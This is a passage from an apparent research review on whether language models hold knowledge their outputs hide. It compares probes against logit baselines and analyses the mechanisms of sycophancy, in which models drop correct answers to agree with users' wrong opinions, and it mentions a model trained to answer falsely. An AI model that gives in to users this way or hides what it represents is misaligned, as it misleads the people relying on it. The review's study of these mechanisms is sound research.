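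The logits may still hold information about these answers. An answer with a probability of 0.1 percent is missing from 1,000 samples about 37 percent of the time, but a researcher can still compute its probability exactly from the logits. The count may also include questions on which P(True) succeeds. It therefore shows that the model has trouble producing certain answers that a probe recognises, but it doesn't show that the model's output contains no information about them.

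The probe's lead also shrank when Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to select answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of the 1,000 samples gave an average accuracy of 23.7 percent with the probe and 22.3 percent with cloze scoring, compared with 21.2 percent for the model's usual answer. A perfect selector would have reached 44.3 percent, so the probe often scored a wrong answer above a correct one that the model had generated.

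The probe may also have partly learnt what an ordinary answer looks like, because its correct training examples were all the model's most likely answers, while its incorrect ones came from very random sampling. In addition, the definition requires the probe to beat *every* external method, but the researchers tested only three, none of them trained on labelled answers. A classifier trained on the full logits would also count as external, and at the same token position it could match almost any linear probe on the last layer, though not necessarily one on an earlier layer.

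### Correct answers with a low probability

Further training can make a model give many of the answers it previously missed. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on factual questions. They rewarded correct answers, allowed no written reasoning, and removed test questions about any fact that appeared in training. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on one set of real search queries rose from 30.2 to 46.4 percent.

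Before this training, they had sampled 128 answers to each test question. Among questions that the model at first got wrong, training fixed about 52 percent of those with 9 to 16 correct samples, but only 6 to 13 percent of those with none. When the researchers sampled 256 answers, the original model could usually produce the facts that the trained model gave at once. Most of these answers therefore had a low probability in the original model's output, and training raised it. A few of the corrections may be better guesses, but the model is unlikely to have simply learnt the answers during training, because the researchers had removed shared facts.

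Changing the prompt can also help. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could usually supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. They counted it as known only if the model usually answered all four of their questions about it, two of which asked for the fact in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall 25 to 33 percent. The definitions widen this gap somewhat, because encoding required success on only one of two tasks, while knowledge required success on all four questions.

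The reverse questions are a clearer comparison. For instance, a model may be able to name the club where the band Oasis played its first gig, but not the band that played its first gig at that club. Models did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they had to produce the answer, but equally well on both when they picked it from a list of options. Here the multiple-choice output recovers knowledge that the generated answer misses, without any need to examine the activations.

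### A direction that separates correct answers from wrong ones

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, looked for a direction in the residual stream that separates correct answers from incorrect ones. They ran the model on a question followed by one candidate answer and recorded the vector h at the last token, scaled to length 1. The direction is

δ = average over questions of [h(correct answer) − average h(wrong answers)]

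Fifty questions are enough to compute δ. The predicted answer to a new question is the candidate whose vector has the largest dot product with δ.

Armstrong and colleagues used cloze scoring as their main baseline. Across five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the direction scored up to 32.0 percentage points higher on factual questions. On a set of school science questions, for example, Qwen-2.5-1.5B scored 41.0 percent with cloze scoring and 61.1 percent with the direction. They suggest that the models' hidden states contain more information about correctness than their output reflects.

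Cloze scoring is a weak baseline because it measures how likely a particular wording is. The probability of a correct answer may be spread over several phrasings, and a wrong answer may score well just because its words are common. A lettered prompt avoids both problems, but it also gives the model the advantage of comparing the options. The direction and cloze scoring both assess one candidate at a time, so comparing them is a fair test of whether a hidden state contains something that the wording's probability misses. Testing whether a model knows more than anyone could learn from its output also requires considering the lettered answer.

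The direction outperformed cloze scoring by the most on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite popular misconceptions. Cloze scoring was right on 28.7 to 39.5 percent of its questions and the direction on 72.1 to 81.2 percent. Many people write popular misconceptions, so their wording can easily be more probable than that of the truth. The benchmark thus selects questions on which cloze scoring does badly. A direction computed from 50 of its questions may also pick up the style of its correct answers, which often deny or qualify a claim. A direction from the science questions did not transfer to TruthfulQA, which is consistent with this explanation. Armstrong and colleagues instead take the failed transfer as evidence that models represent different kinds of correctness separately. The large gain is compatible with both explanations, and it is weak evidence that the model has withheld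 the truth.

### Calibration and equal training

*Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the accuracy of linear probes and output probabilities in two much older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of two-choice questions. The probes were always more accurate, but the margin varied widely. For GPT-J, the probe scored 62.5 percent on general yes-or-no questions, against 61.8 percent for the output probabilities. The scores were 88.6 against 84.1 percent on science questions, and 71.0 against 50.4 percent on true and false statements.

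They then compared the confidence of the probe and the output when the two disagreed. If a model represented the truth internally but output something else, the probe should often be confidently right while the output was confidently wrong. Only the set of true and false statements had many such cases, and the probe also made many errors there. On the other datasets, at least one of the two was usually uncertain. On the general and science questions, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. A weighted average of the two raised GPT-J's accuracy on the science questions to 90.5 percent, so each held information the other lacked.

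Liu and colleagues attribute much of the probes' advantage to calibration. Well-calibrated predictions made with 70 percent confidence are right about 70 percent of the time. The probes had learnt calibration from labelled examples of the task, while the models answered without any. To make the comparison more even, the researchers fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-and-answer pairs. Its answers then beat the probe by 6.9 points on the science questions and 4.0 on the true and false statements, but still trailed it by 1.7 on the general questions.

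In a talk on this work, also titled *Cognitive Dissonance*, Casper says that the fine-tuned model also did better than probes trained for consistency without labels. Casper concludes that a probe's higher score mostly reflects the probe's training and probably doesn't reveal latent knowledge. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the fine-tuned model's success doesn't show that the right answers were easy to read from the original logits. But because the probes read the last layer, a linear classifier on all the logits could have matched them almost exactly.

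### A misplaced threshold

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found a case where almost the whole gap between a probe and the model's answers came from a single number. They asked Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. Half did, and the researchers had made the other half invalid by changing their meaning, for example by adding a "not". The model answered YES every time, so it was right on exactly half. A linear probe on its middle layers separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on logical structures that were not in the probe's training data.

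The information was also in the logits. Let

margin = logit of YES − logit of NO

The model answers YES if the margin is above zero, which it was in all 1,200 cases. But valid conclusions tended to have higher margins, and the margin alone separated them from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.887. If an invalid conclusion has a margin of 2.5 and a valid one has a margin of 3.5, for example, the model answers YES to both. A cut-off of 2.93, the average of the fitted values, classifies both correctly. Using a cut-off fitted on other logical structures raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Adding four worked examples to the prompt had about the same effect, mainly because it shifted the margins to centre on zero.

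The probe outperformed the margin by 0.076 in this model and by only 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version. Villuri and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompt across five models. In 90 variants with meaningful labels such as YES and NO, accuracy depended mostly on how far the margins were offset from zero, while the ranking of the margins changed much less. The smallest model already had an offset before preference training, which teaches a model to give answers people like, so that training did not create the offset.

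Averages over all trials can hide a larger difference on the wrong answers. The 4-billion-parameter model made 82 mistakes, and the probe gave the right verdict on 63.4 percent of them. This comparison favors the probe, because selecting the model's mistakes guarantees that its own answers score zero, and any readout that makes different mistakes will do better. Still, the probe did recover something that a new threshold could not, since moving the threshold did not improve this model's accuracy.

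In another task, the researchers described an ant's moves on a grid and asked whether a stated final position was right. Qwen3-0.6B again always said YES. On paths of two or three moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.587 and the probe 0.704. On longer paths, neither was far above chance, probably because the model had not worked out the position. The short paths are the best evidence in this study that activations can contain a partly computed result that the margin does not reflect. But the margin is only the difference between two logits, so other logits might have contained that result.

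When the 4-billion-parameter model had to answer with arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, the AUROC of its margin fell to 0.03 for one order of the options, which means the margin ranked nearly every pair the wrong way round. Reversing the sign would correct this, but no cut-off can. Lettered output is therefore not always the strongest baseline, and a careful study should try more than one.

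### What hidden states add to a strong output baseline

The model's text can also predict whether its answer is right. When Villuri and colleagues asked the 4-billion-parameter model to write conclusions instead of judging them, ten features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.947, compared with 0.818 for probes on the hidden states. The models often failed by writing fragments, which anyone reading the answer could see.

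Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, therefore measured how much hidden states add once a classifier already has the output. Their baseline combined the answer, its form and text, the prompt, summaries of the token probabilities, and the agreement between repeated samples. The quantity of interest is

gain = AUROC(output and hidden state) − AUROC(output)

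One task was to recall the codes of cyberattack techniques and software weaknesses, and a response counted as wrong if it contained a code that does not exist. The other was to answer multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| Model and task | Output only | Hidden state only | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, codes | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, codes | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
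| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

On the codes, hidden states alone predicted errors well but added almost nothing to the output baseline, which was already close to perfect, largely because the code itself often revealed the error. Hidden states added more on multiple-choice questions, where they also beat the output baseline when used alone. Llama often explained its choice, and including the full text of its response in the baseline reduced the gain from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Qwen usually wrote only a letter, so the same change had little effect.

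The remaining gain is real, but it was not measured against the full logits. For the multiple-choice task, the baseline compressed the token probabilities and repeated samples into six numbers, such as the uncertainty over the four letters. The probe read the hidden state at the letter the model had just written, one step after the logits that produced that letter. It predicted only whether the chosen answer was wrong, not which of the other three options was right.

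### How many logits are enough

The study by Fedzechkina and colleagues suggests that a few dozen logits can contain much of what a probe finds in the hidden states. They showed computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects to three vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The prompt might be "Is there a blue sphere in the image?", with an instruction to reply in one word. They then trained probes, which were small neural networks, to predict properties of the scene from the hidden states or from sets of logits for the first word of the reply.

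For Qwen3-VL-8B, the best hidden state predicted the colour of the object in question with 83 percent accuracy, where chance is 12 percent. Two logits, roughly those for "yes" and "no", gave only 16 percent. Adding other spellings of the two words, for 10 to 13 logits in total, raised this to 46 percent. Using 30 to 40 logits, about as many as the model has layers, gave 84 percent, as good as the hidden state. The logits also contained information about properties that the prompt did not mention, such as the object's size when the question gave only its colour.

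Other properties were harder to recover. The object's material could be predicted with 83 percent accuracy from the hidden state and 69 percent from the best set of logits, compared with 50 percent by chance. The size of the background objects was predictable from the hidden state but not from any set of logits.

With about 15 times as many logits as layers, accuracy on the object's colour fell back to chance. The larger set of logits includes the smaller one, so it cannot contain less information. The networks must therefore have overfitted, learning accidental patterns in the training examples. Fedzechkina and colleagues did not test the whole vocabulary, and they used the same tokens for every query, choosing those with the highest scores anywhere in the training data. An interface that returns the top 20 scores for each query would give a set of tokens that varies between queries, which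 could be harder to use.

Recovering these properties of a picture is different from recovering a true answer that the model contradicts. But the experiment shows that "the logits" can mean anything from two numbers to several hundred thousand, and that failing to recover information from two of them is little evidence that the rest lack it.

### When the logits suffice

When the answer is a single word and the model's error is a constant preference for one response, a researcher can often correct the error by fitting a new cut-off to the exact scores of a few tokens, without using activations. This worked without retraining the model in experiments by Villuri and colleagues, but the fitted cut-off carried over only partly to a differently worded prompt.

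The full logits should also be enough wherever a linear probe works on the last layer at the position where the answer begins. This can hold even for a model trained to answer falsely, such as Jayabahu's, if the classifier on the logits has labels similar to the probe's and enough numerical precision. The logits of the possible answer tokens alone might not be enough.

Hidden states are more likely to hold information that the output logits lack when the useful signal is in a middle layer, when the model has only partly worked out the answer, or when the answer is a phrase that the model rarely produces. Even then, to show this, a probe should beat P(True), a lettered prompt and a classifier trained on the same examples. Most of the evidence comes from honest errors in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it may not apply to lies or sycophancy.

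It makes sense to start with the four letters' logits for the helium question. If the user's remark adds about the same amount to the suggested letter's logit on every question, subtracting that amount would restore many of the correct answers. If helium still ranked below another option after this correction, and also did badly under the other output readouts, a probe that ranked it first would be much stronger evidence of hidden knowledge.

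## Whether the correct answer is computed and then overridden

Two accounts could explain why a user's remark changes a model's answer from helium, which is correct, to hydrogen. In the override account, the middle layers compute helium at the last position of the prompt, and later layers replace it with hydrogen. In the misdirection account, information from the remark reaches that position before the model has looked up any answer, and causes it to look up hydrogen instead. The last position then never holds helium as its answer, even if the relevant facts remain in the weights or at earlier tokens.

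If late layers override the correct answer, a researcher could find it by reading the vector at the last position halfway through the network, and removing the components that replace it should restore it. If the lookup went to the wrong option, that vector may not contain the correct answer, and the researcher would have to read earlier tokens or repeat the question without the remark.

### False examples in the prompt

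Early evidence for the override account came from prompts with mislabelled examples. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, gave language models a list of labelled items and asked them to label a new one. In a toy version, the prompt might label tomato, garlic and kale as "sport" and then ask about beet. Every item in a class got the same wrong label. On 14 real datasets, the 6-billion-parameter model GPT-J was right 65.5 percent of the time after true examples and 37.4 percent after false ones. Its errors tended to follow the false labels.

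Halawi and colleagues then applied the logit lens at every layer. On most datasets, accuracy was about the same after true and false examples until layers 13 to 14, when it began to fall after the false ones. Skipping all the layers after 16 raised accuracy after false examples from 37.4 to 47.7 percent. Zeroing only the attention heads in those layers raised it to 47.6 percent, while zeroing only the feed-forward blocks raised it to 38.0 percent.

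Five attention heads caused much of the drop in accuracy after false examples. They attend to the labels of earlier items from the same class as the new one and make the model more likely to repeat those labels. The researchers chose these heads using only the toy task, but zeroing them closed an average of 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap on the real datasets, with little loss of accuracy after true examples.

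This is at most a partial override. Without its late layers, GPT-J recovered about 10 of the 28 percentage points it had lost, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX recovered about 1 of 16. So most of the lost accuracy was also missing from the logit lens predictions at the cut-off layer. Stopping at the layer where the curves diverge also helped on most datasets when the examples were correct, so false labels can't fully explain the benefit. Still, the middle layers seem to assess the item. When Halawi and colleagues replaced the labels "Positive" and "Negative" with "A" and "B" in one task, stopping early no longer beat chance, which suggests that the middle layers had been using the labels' ordinary meanings.

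GPT-J is also trained only to predict text. After forty examples that label vegetables as sports, "sport" is a reasonable prediction for the next word, so it is not clear that the model has output anything it represents as false.

### Wrong opinions seen through the logit lens

A user's opinion is closer to the helium case. In *When Truth Is Overridden*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) put a sentence such as "I believe the right answer is B" before four-choice questions, always naming a wrong option. Seven models with roughly 7 billion parameters each agreed with the user 63.7 percent of the time on average, including on questions they would have missed anyway.

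To follow the choice through the layers, they read the logits of the four letters with the logit lens and rescaled them:

score(x) = (logit of x − lowest logit) / (highest logit − lowest logit)

The option with the highest logit scores 1 and the one with the lowest scores 0. If the logits for A to D are 2, 5, 3 and 4, D scores 2/3. It also scores 2/3 if they are 2.00, 2.03, 2.01 and 2.02, so the score shows the options' order and relative spacing but not how strongly a layer favours any of them.

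In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, neither the right answer nor the user's had a clear lead in the first ten layers. Around layers 16 to 19, the right answer pulled ahead if the prompt contained no user opinion, and the user's answer pulled ahead if it contained one. Wang and colleagues write that with an opinion in the prompt the model "never establishes a strong preference for the correct answer", as the misdirection account predicts, although their paper's title suggests an override.

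They also swapped activations between runs with and without the opinion, at the layer where the two output distributions differed most. Inserting the state from the run without an opinion cut Llama's sycophancy by 36 percent, and the reverse swap raised it to 47 percent. But for Llama this was layer 32, the last layer, where the swap would work whether the model had overridden helium or never retrieved it.

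In *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a tuned lens for three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, because the logit lens can be unreliable in middle layers. They took the logit of the answer each model gave without a suggestion and subtracted the logit of the answer suggested in the prompt. For prompts without a suggestion, the difference stayed near zero through the early and middle layers and then rose sharply. With a suggestion, the last layer favoured the suggested answer when the model had to reply directly. These results also give no sign that the models favoured the right answer in earlier layers, though a tuned lens is a weak test of that.

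### Heads that respond to false claims

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* argues for a different kind of override, in which the model registers that the user is wrong but agrees anyway. Pandey gave twelve models, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, prompts of the form "I believe the answer to this question is X. Am I correct?", where X was right in half the prompts and wrong in the rest. Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output at the end of the prompt differed between the two halves, then ranked them again on a second task, which used different facts and asked whether a statement was true or false. Pandey calls this second task "factual lying", although it doesn't ask the model to lie.

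Between 40 and 87 percent of the top heads were the same in both rankings, including 13 of the top 15 for Gemma-2-2B. The overlap fell to 5 of 15 when the second task no longer involved judging correctness, so the shared heads are not just those that are active in every task.

Pandey then zeroed Gemma's 13 shared heads. The model's agreement with wrong opinions rose from 28 to 81 percent, while its accuracy on the true-or-false task went from 69 to 70 percent. If only those heads had represented whether a claim was true, accuracy should have fallen to about 50 percent. Other parts of the model must therefore be able to pass the judgement on to the words "True" and "False", or the model must hold enough copies of it that losing 13 heads does not matter. Pandey concludes that the heads control deference rather than knowledge.

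The heads may receive a judgment of whether a claim is true from elsewhere in the model and turn it into disagreement, which would make them a poor candidate for where the knowledge is stored. In Gemma, the heads share a direction that raises the logits of words like "none" and "neither" at one end and "yes" and "agreed" at the other. Removing a push towards "no" would make the model agree with more wrong claims, possibly without changing its choice between "True" and "False". The evidence that the heads specifically help the model resist error would be stronger if zeroing them left agreement with *correct* opinions unchanged.

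Gemma's top shared heads attend to much the same punctuation and template words whether the user is right or wrong. The difference in their output must then come from the values at those earlier tokens, so the cache already contained information about correctness there.

The accuracy figures for the other models are less useful. Qwen3-8B scored 50 percent both before and after Pandey zeroed its shared heads. The task pairs each question with a right and a wrong claim, so a model that always says "True" would also score 50 percent. Because Qwen3-8B started at chance, its unchanged accuracy is not evidence of where it holds knowledge. Qwen2.5-32B is a better second case, since its accuracy started at 68.5 percent and fell only to 67.5.

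Before any intervention, Qwen3-8B agreed with every wrong opinion. Zeroing its shared heads reduced agreement by 61 percentage points, the opposite of the effect in Gemma. The same kind of head can evidently help one model resist wrong opinions and help another agree with them. In Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the outputs of the 57 shared heads with their averages changed agreement by 3.5 points, no more than doing the same to random heads. Pandey attributes this to redundancy in large models.

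### A middle-layer peak that disappears with size

Pandey also looked for an override directly with the logit lens. At each layer, the lens gives the log-odds of one reply over the opposite one. Pandey averaged these over the trials where the model resisted the wrong opinion, and subtracted the average over the trials where it gave in. If this difference is largest in a middle layer and shrinks towards the end, Pandey takes that as the mark of a right answer that late layers override. The size of the peak is

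excess = (largest difference − final difference) / final difference

| Model | Largest difference | Final difference | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 20.12, layer 19 of 26 | 8.87 | 127% |
| Mistral-7B | 6.60, layer 30 of 32 | 3.49 | 89% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1.86, last of 80 | 1.86 | 0% |

In the largest model, the difference was greatest at the very end, so there was no sign of a separate overriding stage. Pandey suggests that at 70 billion parameters the override is spread over many components, but the model may equally have no override. Because there was only one model from each of three families, the trend could also come mostly from differences in design or training rather than size.

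Even the 127 percent is hard to interpret. It compares the averages of two groups of trials, and a large gap between them does not show which reply the middle layers favoured when Gemma gave in. On those trials, the layers might have leaned towards "no" and then switched to "yes", or leaned towards "yes" all along while leaning strongly towards "no" in the other group.

### Three runs of the helium question

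Chen and colleagues designed an experiment to separate the presence of a user's opinion from the choice of an answer. In addition to the plain and misled runs of each question, they added a run without an opinion in which they swapped the letters of the correct option and one wrong option.

| Run | Letter for helium | User's opinion | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | D | none | D |
| Misled | D | B | B |
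| Label-swapped | B | none | B |

Chen and colleagues ran the model on plain, misled and label-swapped prompts, each ending just before the answer letter. The model answers B in both the misled and label-swapped runs, but B is wrong only in the misled run. They then patched the residual stream at the last position from the plain run into each of the other two, one layer at a time.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, patching the label-swapped run had almost no effect up to layer 16 and a large effect from layer 17. The logit lens showed the same transition, with all four letters near 25 percent probability up to layer 16. After that, the right letter rose in the plain run and the user's letter rose in the misled run. The right letter never led in the misled run before losing to the user's letter.

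Patching the misled run began to work earlier, around layer 12. At layer 14, the state from the plain run doesn't yet contain the letter D, since inserting it into the label-swapped run leaves the answer at B. But inserting the same state into the misled run moves the answer towards D. Chen and colleagues infer that the patch works by removing the user's opinion, which had reached the last position by then. The later layers can then look up the answer from the options as they would have without the remark.

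The heads also fall into two groups. Chen and colleagues found "opinion heads" before layer 17, which affect the misled run but have little effect on the label-swapped one, and "retrieval heads" from layer 17 on, which affect both. They used probes to read the right letter from the retrieval heads' outputs in the plain run and the user's wrong letter in the misled run. In the misled run, the opinion heads' outputs contained the user's letter, with no strong trace of the right one. The test used only questions on which the model had been sycophantic, so the sycophancy rate started at 100 percent. Replacing the outputs of four opinion heads with those from the plain run cut it to 13.5 percent. In Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B the signal was spread over more heads, and replacing the outputs of ten cut the rate to 18.6 and 23.0 percent, respectively.

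The opinion heads seem to carry something closer to "the option the user named" than to "hydrogen". To test this, Chen and colleagues took pairs of unrelated trivia questions, each with its own wrong opinion, and copied head outputs from one into the other. Copying a retrieval head's output made the first question's wrong answer more likely in the second. Copying an opinion head's output had about a fifth of that effect, as expected if the output is a reference that only makes sense in its own prompt. The opinion heads also mattered when the user described hydrogen as the lightest and most abundant element without naming it or its letter, so they do more than repeat a word, unlike the copying heads in GPT-J.

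This is strong evidence for misdirection, but the label-swapped control can only show when the model chooses a *letter*. Helium is the right answer in both the plain and the label-swapped run, so if the last position already held the word "helium" at layer 14, copying it from one run to the other would change nothing. The probes predicted letters too. The trivia experiment only partly addresses this gap, because it examines what selected heads carry after a wrong opinion, not everything at the last position. A probe that scored each option's meaning, regardless of its letter, could still find helium there in a misled run. The experiments also cover only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

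Chen and colleagues checked whether training a model as an assistant creates this mechanism. Seven of the ten strongest early heads were the same in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which had no such training. The assistant version's ten strongest early heads had more than twice as much effect in that version as in the base model, while the retrieval heads were practically unchanged. Training seems to have strengthened the influence of the user's opinion without changing the lookup.

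### "Are you sure?"

Unlike a user who states an opinion, one who only says "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" gives the model no alternative answer to look for. When Chen and colleagues used this reply, Llama abandoned its correct answer on 38.6 percent of questions, Mistral on 10.7 percent, and Gemma on 0.8 percent.

When the user challenged Llama's answer, only 4 of the 10 strongest early heads were the same as when the user proposed a particular wrong answer, compared with 8 of 10 for each of the other ways of stating an opinion. Several of the heads that differed strongly encoded the model's original, correct answer after the challenge. Restoring their earlier outputs moved the model back towards that answer, and Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the answer they encode.

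The override account fits better here, since the right answer is present at the last position while the model abandons it. However, the model had already written that answer in its first reply, so the heads may have read "D" from the conversation. Their activity shows that the model can identify the answer it is abandoning, but not that it worked out again that the answer was true.

### Several voices against one

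Kumarappan and Mujoo (2026), in *Not Just RLHF*, put Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under heavier pressure. They took 400 humanities questions that the model, on its own, answered correctly with a probability above 80 percent. They then added to the prompt arguments from three other language models for the same wrong answer, followed by a statement that all three agreed. On 75.75 percent of questions, this left the model's state at layer 25 closer to the typical state for the wrong letter than to that for the right one, compared with 44 percent after a single user's forceful assertion. This was their main measure, and it does not count written answers.

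Kumarappan and Mujoo also trained a probe at each layer to predict the right letter when the question appeared alone, then applied it unchanged to the runs under pressure. If the pressure had only blurred the signal, the probe's accuracy would have fallen towards 25 percent, the chance rate for four letters. In the last layer it fell to 18.75 percent, and to 1.5 percent when the prompt presented the other models' arguments as Llama's own earlier turns. Random noise can't produce a score that low, so the activations must have pointed systematically to another letter, which they call substitution instead of loss. Under a single user's assertion, the probe still scored 35.5 percent, which could mean a blurred signal on many questions or a mixture of intact and substituted answers.

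However, the model may only have changed the signal for its upcoming answer. The probe was trained on runs in which the model was about to write the correct letter, so it may have learned to detect the upcoming letter rather than the correct one. Jayabahu's probes trained only on ally trials had the same weakness. A score below chance rules out the possibility that the answer signal was just noise, but a retrained probe might still find the correct letter, as one found the true bit in Jayabahu's game.

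Patching better shows when the pressure acts. Kumarappan and Mujoo took the last position's state from a run with the question alone and inserted it into the run under pressure. This had no effect at layers 10 to 12, but it restored about 38 percent of the lost probability of the right answer at layer 14, about 87 percent at layer 16, and about 97 percent from layer 18 on. The figures from layer 18 on are uninformative because the inserted state probably contains the right letter by then. Layers 14 to 16 are more informative because they come before the point at which Chen and colleagues saw the same model choose a letter, so the pressure appears to change the last position's state before the lookup. This comparison is loose, since the prompts differ and the two groups may number the layers differently.

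Another experiment counts against the idea that the model still holds a complete right answer when it gives the wrong one. Kumarappan and Mujoo used a sparse autoencoder to split the layer-19 state into features and reset the 100 that the pressure had changed most. The probability of the suggested wrong answer dropped by 21.9 percentage points, but that of the right answer rose by only 3.5. Most of the rest went to the other two wrong options. If layer 19 had still held a complete right answer, suppressing the suggested one should have raised the right answer's probability more. However, the method is crude, and passing the state through the autoencoder without resetting any features was enough to change the probabilities noticeably.

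Having one of the three other models argue for the right answer helped far more, cutting the share of questions on which the pressure succeeded from 75.75 to 5.25 percent. Stating the right answer without an argument had most of the same effect. The model seems to respond mainly to which option someone endorses, much as one would expect from the opinion heads.

### "This claim is wrong" and "the answer is D"

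A model could register that the user's claim is wrong and still fail to retrieve the right answer, just as a person can be sure that Sydney is not the capital of Australia without thinking of Canberra. To reply "no" to Pandey's question, "Am I correct?", the model only needs to register the error. Chen and colleagues' question requires a choice among four options, and they probe for the letter of the right one.

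The two studies also subtract different things. Pandey compares prompts containing a wrong opinion with prompts containing a correct one. Both contain an opinion, so whatever opinions have in common cancels out, leaving mainly the difference between true and false claims. Chen and colleagues compare a prompt containing an opinion with one that has none, which leaves the opinion. They point out that the heads Pandey found therefore probably reflect truthfulness and not the user's view. One model could contain both sets of heads, and both could be active in the same run.

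So the accounts are compatible if "override" means only that the model agrees despite a signal that the claim is false. Whether that signal is present when the model gives in is less certain. Gemma-2-2B resisted 72 percent of the wrong opinions, so an average over all of them mostly describes runs in which it did not give in. Qwen3-8B is a cleaner case because it agreed with every wrong opinion in Pandey's test. A probe trained to distinguish its activations for wrong opinions from those for correct ones also separated false statements from true ones, with an AUROC of 0.85. Its activations therefore differed between wrong and right claims even though its replies did not. That difference might reflect the low probability the model assigns to some answers, which often accompanies falsehood in simple trivia.

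Ying and colleagues' probes, by contrast, barely worked on sycophantic lies. Pandey's explanation is that ordinary trained probes pick up task-specific features, while a difference in means isolates what the tasks share. But Pandey's appendix describes the successful probe as an ordinary logistic regression on the residual stream, so this explanation is incomplete. The labels may matter more. Pandey labeled whether the *user's* claim was false, while Ying and colleagues tested whether the *model's own* answer registers as false once it has given in.

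The accounts do conflict if "override" means that the last position first settles on the right option. The evidence from Wang, Chen and their colleagues is against this for stated opinions in four-choice questions. A direct test of the weaker version of override would use Chen and colleagues' prompts, with the user sometimes right and sometimes wrong, and train a probe at layers 12 to 16 to detect whether the user is wrong. Scoring the probe only on runs where the model adopts the user's wrong answer would show whether Llama represents (B) as false while its later heads retrieve hydrogen.

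The findings so far concern models that answer at once, but a model that reasons in writing first has another chance to look up the answer at each new token. Feng and colleagues report that when a user suggested a wrong answer, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave up a correct answer on 50.5 percent of questions when it replied directly and on 25.1 percent when it reasoned first. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the rate instead rose with reasoning, from 8.1 to 17.2 percent. They also divided the reasoning of their three open models into ten stretches and applied the tuned lens at each. The preference for the suggested answer could grow or fade during the reasoning, so the model's state at the end of the prompt did not determine its final answer.

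## What the cache of earlier tokens holds and what the model reads from it

According to the cache hypothesis, a model records the true answer at an earlier token but, at the position where its answer begins, either fails to retrieve it or retrieves something else. In the helium question, the record might be at the end of the line that offers helium, while the last position receives only information about option B.

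How much information the last position receives from an earlier token depends on attention. Suppose the cached value at option D encodes that D is correct. If an attention head at the last position gives D a weight of 0.9, that information gets through almost intact. If the weight is 0.02, the information is probably lost among the other values, even though the value at D is the same.

A head's layer also limits what it can retrieve. If the model doesn't work out the truth at an earlier token until layer 25, only heads in layer 26 or later can read it.

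### Pointers to earlier tokens

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama-3-70B-Instruct retrieves facts from a story. In each story, two characters fill containers with different drinks, and neither sees what the other does. The model must then say what one of them believes a container holds.

Researchers found a pattern that they call a lookback. An earlier token stores a piece of content, the payload, next to an address. A later token holds a copy of the address, called a pointer. The pointer produces the query, the address produces the key, and attention brings the payload to the later token.

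To test this, they used one story in which the answer was "coffee", the second drink mentioned, and another in which it was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They copied the last position's residual stream from the tea story into the coffee story. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases. But copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was the first drink in the *coffee* story and had not been the model's answer to either story. In those layers, the last position evidently contained something like "the first drink mentioned", and the model had not yet retrieved the drink itself.

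Changing a pointer can therefore produce a wrong answer while the right one is still stored at its original token. Misdirected retrieval, the better-supported account of sycophancy on four-choice questions, could work this way. However, the false beliefs in these stories belong to the characters, and the model reports them correctly.

Models also seem to leave facts at their original tokens when a later sentence changes the situation. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, told four Gemma and Llama models that Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, then asked them to swap the contents. When asked about Box R, the models worked out that it now corresponded to the old Box S and retrieved "sock" from the sentence that first mentioned it. They did not appear to store the new arrangement in full. In Gemma-2-9B, 38 of the 672 attention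 heads were enough for 89 percent accuracy, compared with 34 percent for random sets of the same size. In the Llama models, the information linking boxes to objects was mainly in the keys.

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with probes in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* They gave CodeLlama-13B descriptions of seven boxes, followed by changes to their contents and a question about one box. Linear probes at the last token predicted whether an object was in that box with nearly 90 percent accuracy. Probes that predicted the location of every mentioned object, not just those in the box asked about, stayed below 30 percent accuracy, where chance was about 12 percent. A probe at the last token can therefore miss facts that the model could have retrieved for a different question.

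### A frozen cache and a trained reader

These experiments show what models retrieve, but a cache may contain more than the model normally uses. *Written as a Record, Read as an Address* (Wu and Shomali, 2026) measures the difference. Its prompts list the contents of several boxes, in lines such as "Box F has the needle", and then give an instruction such as "Swap the contents of Box F and Box B". The model must then complete "Box F contains:".

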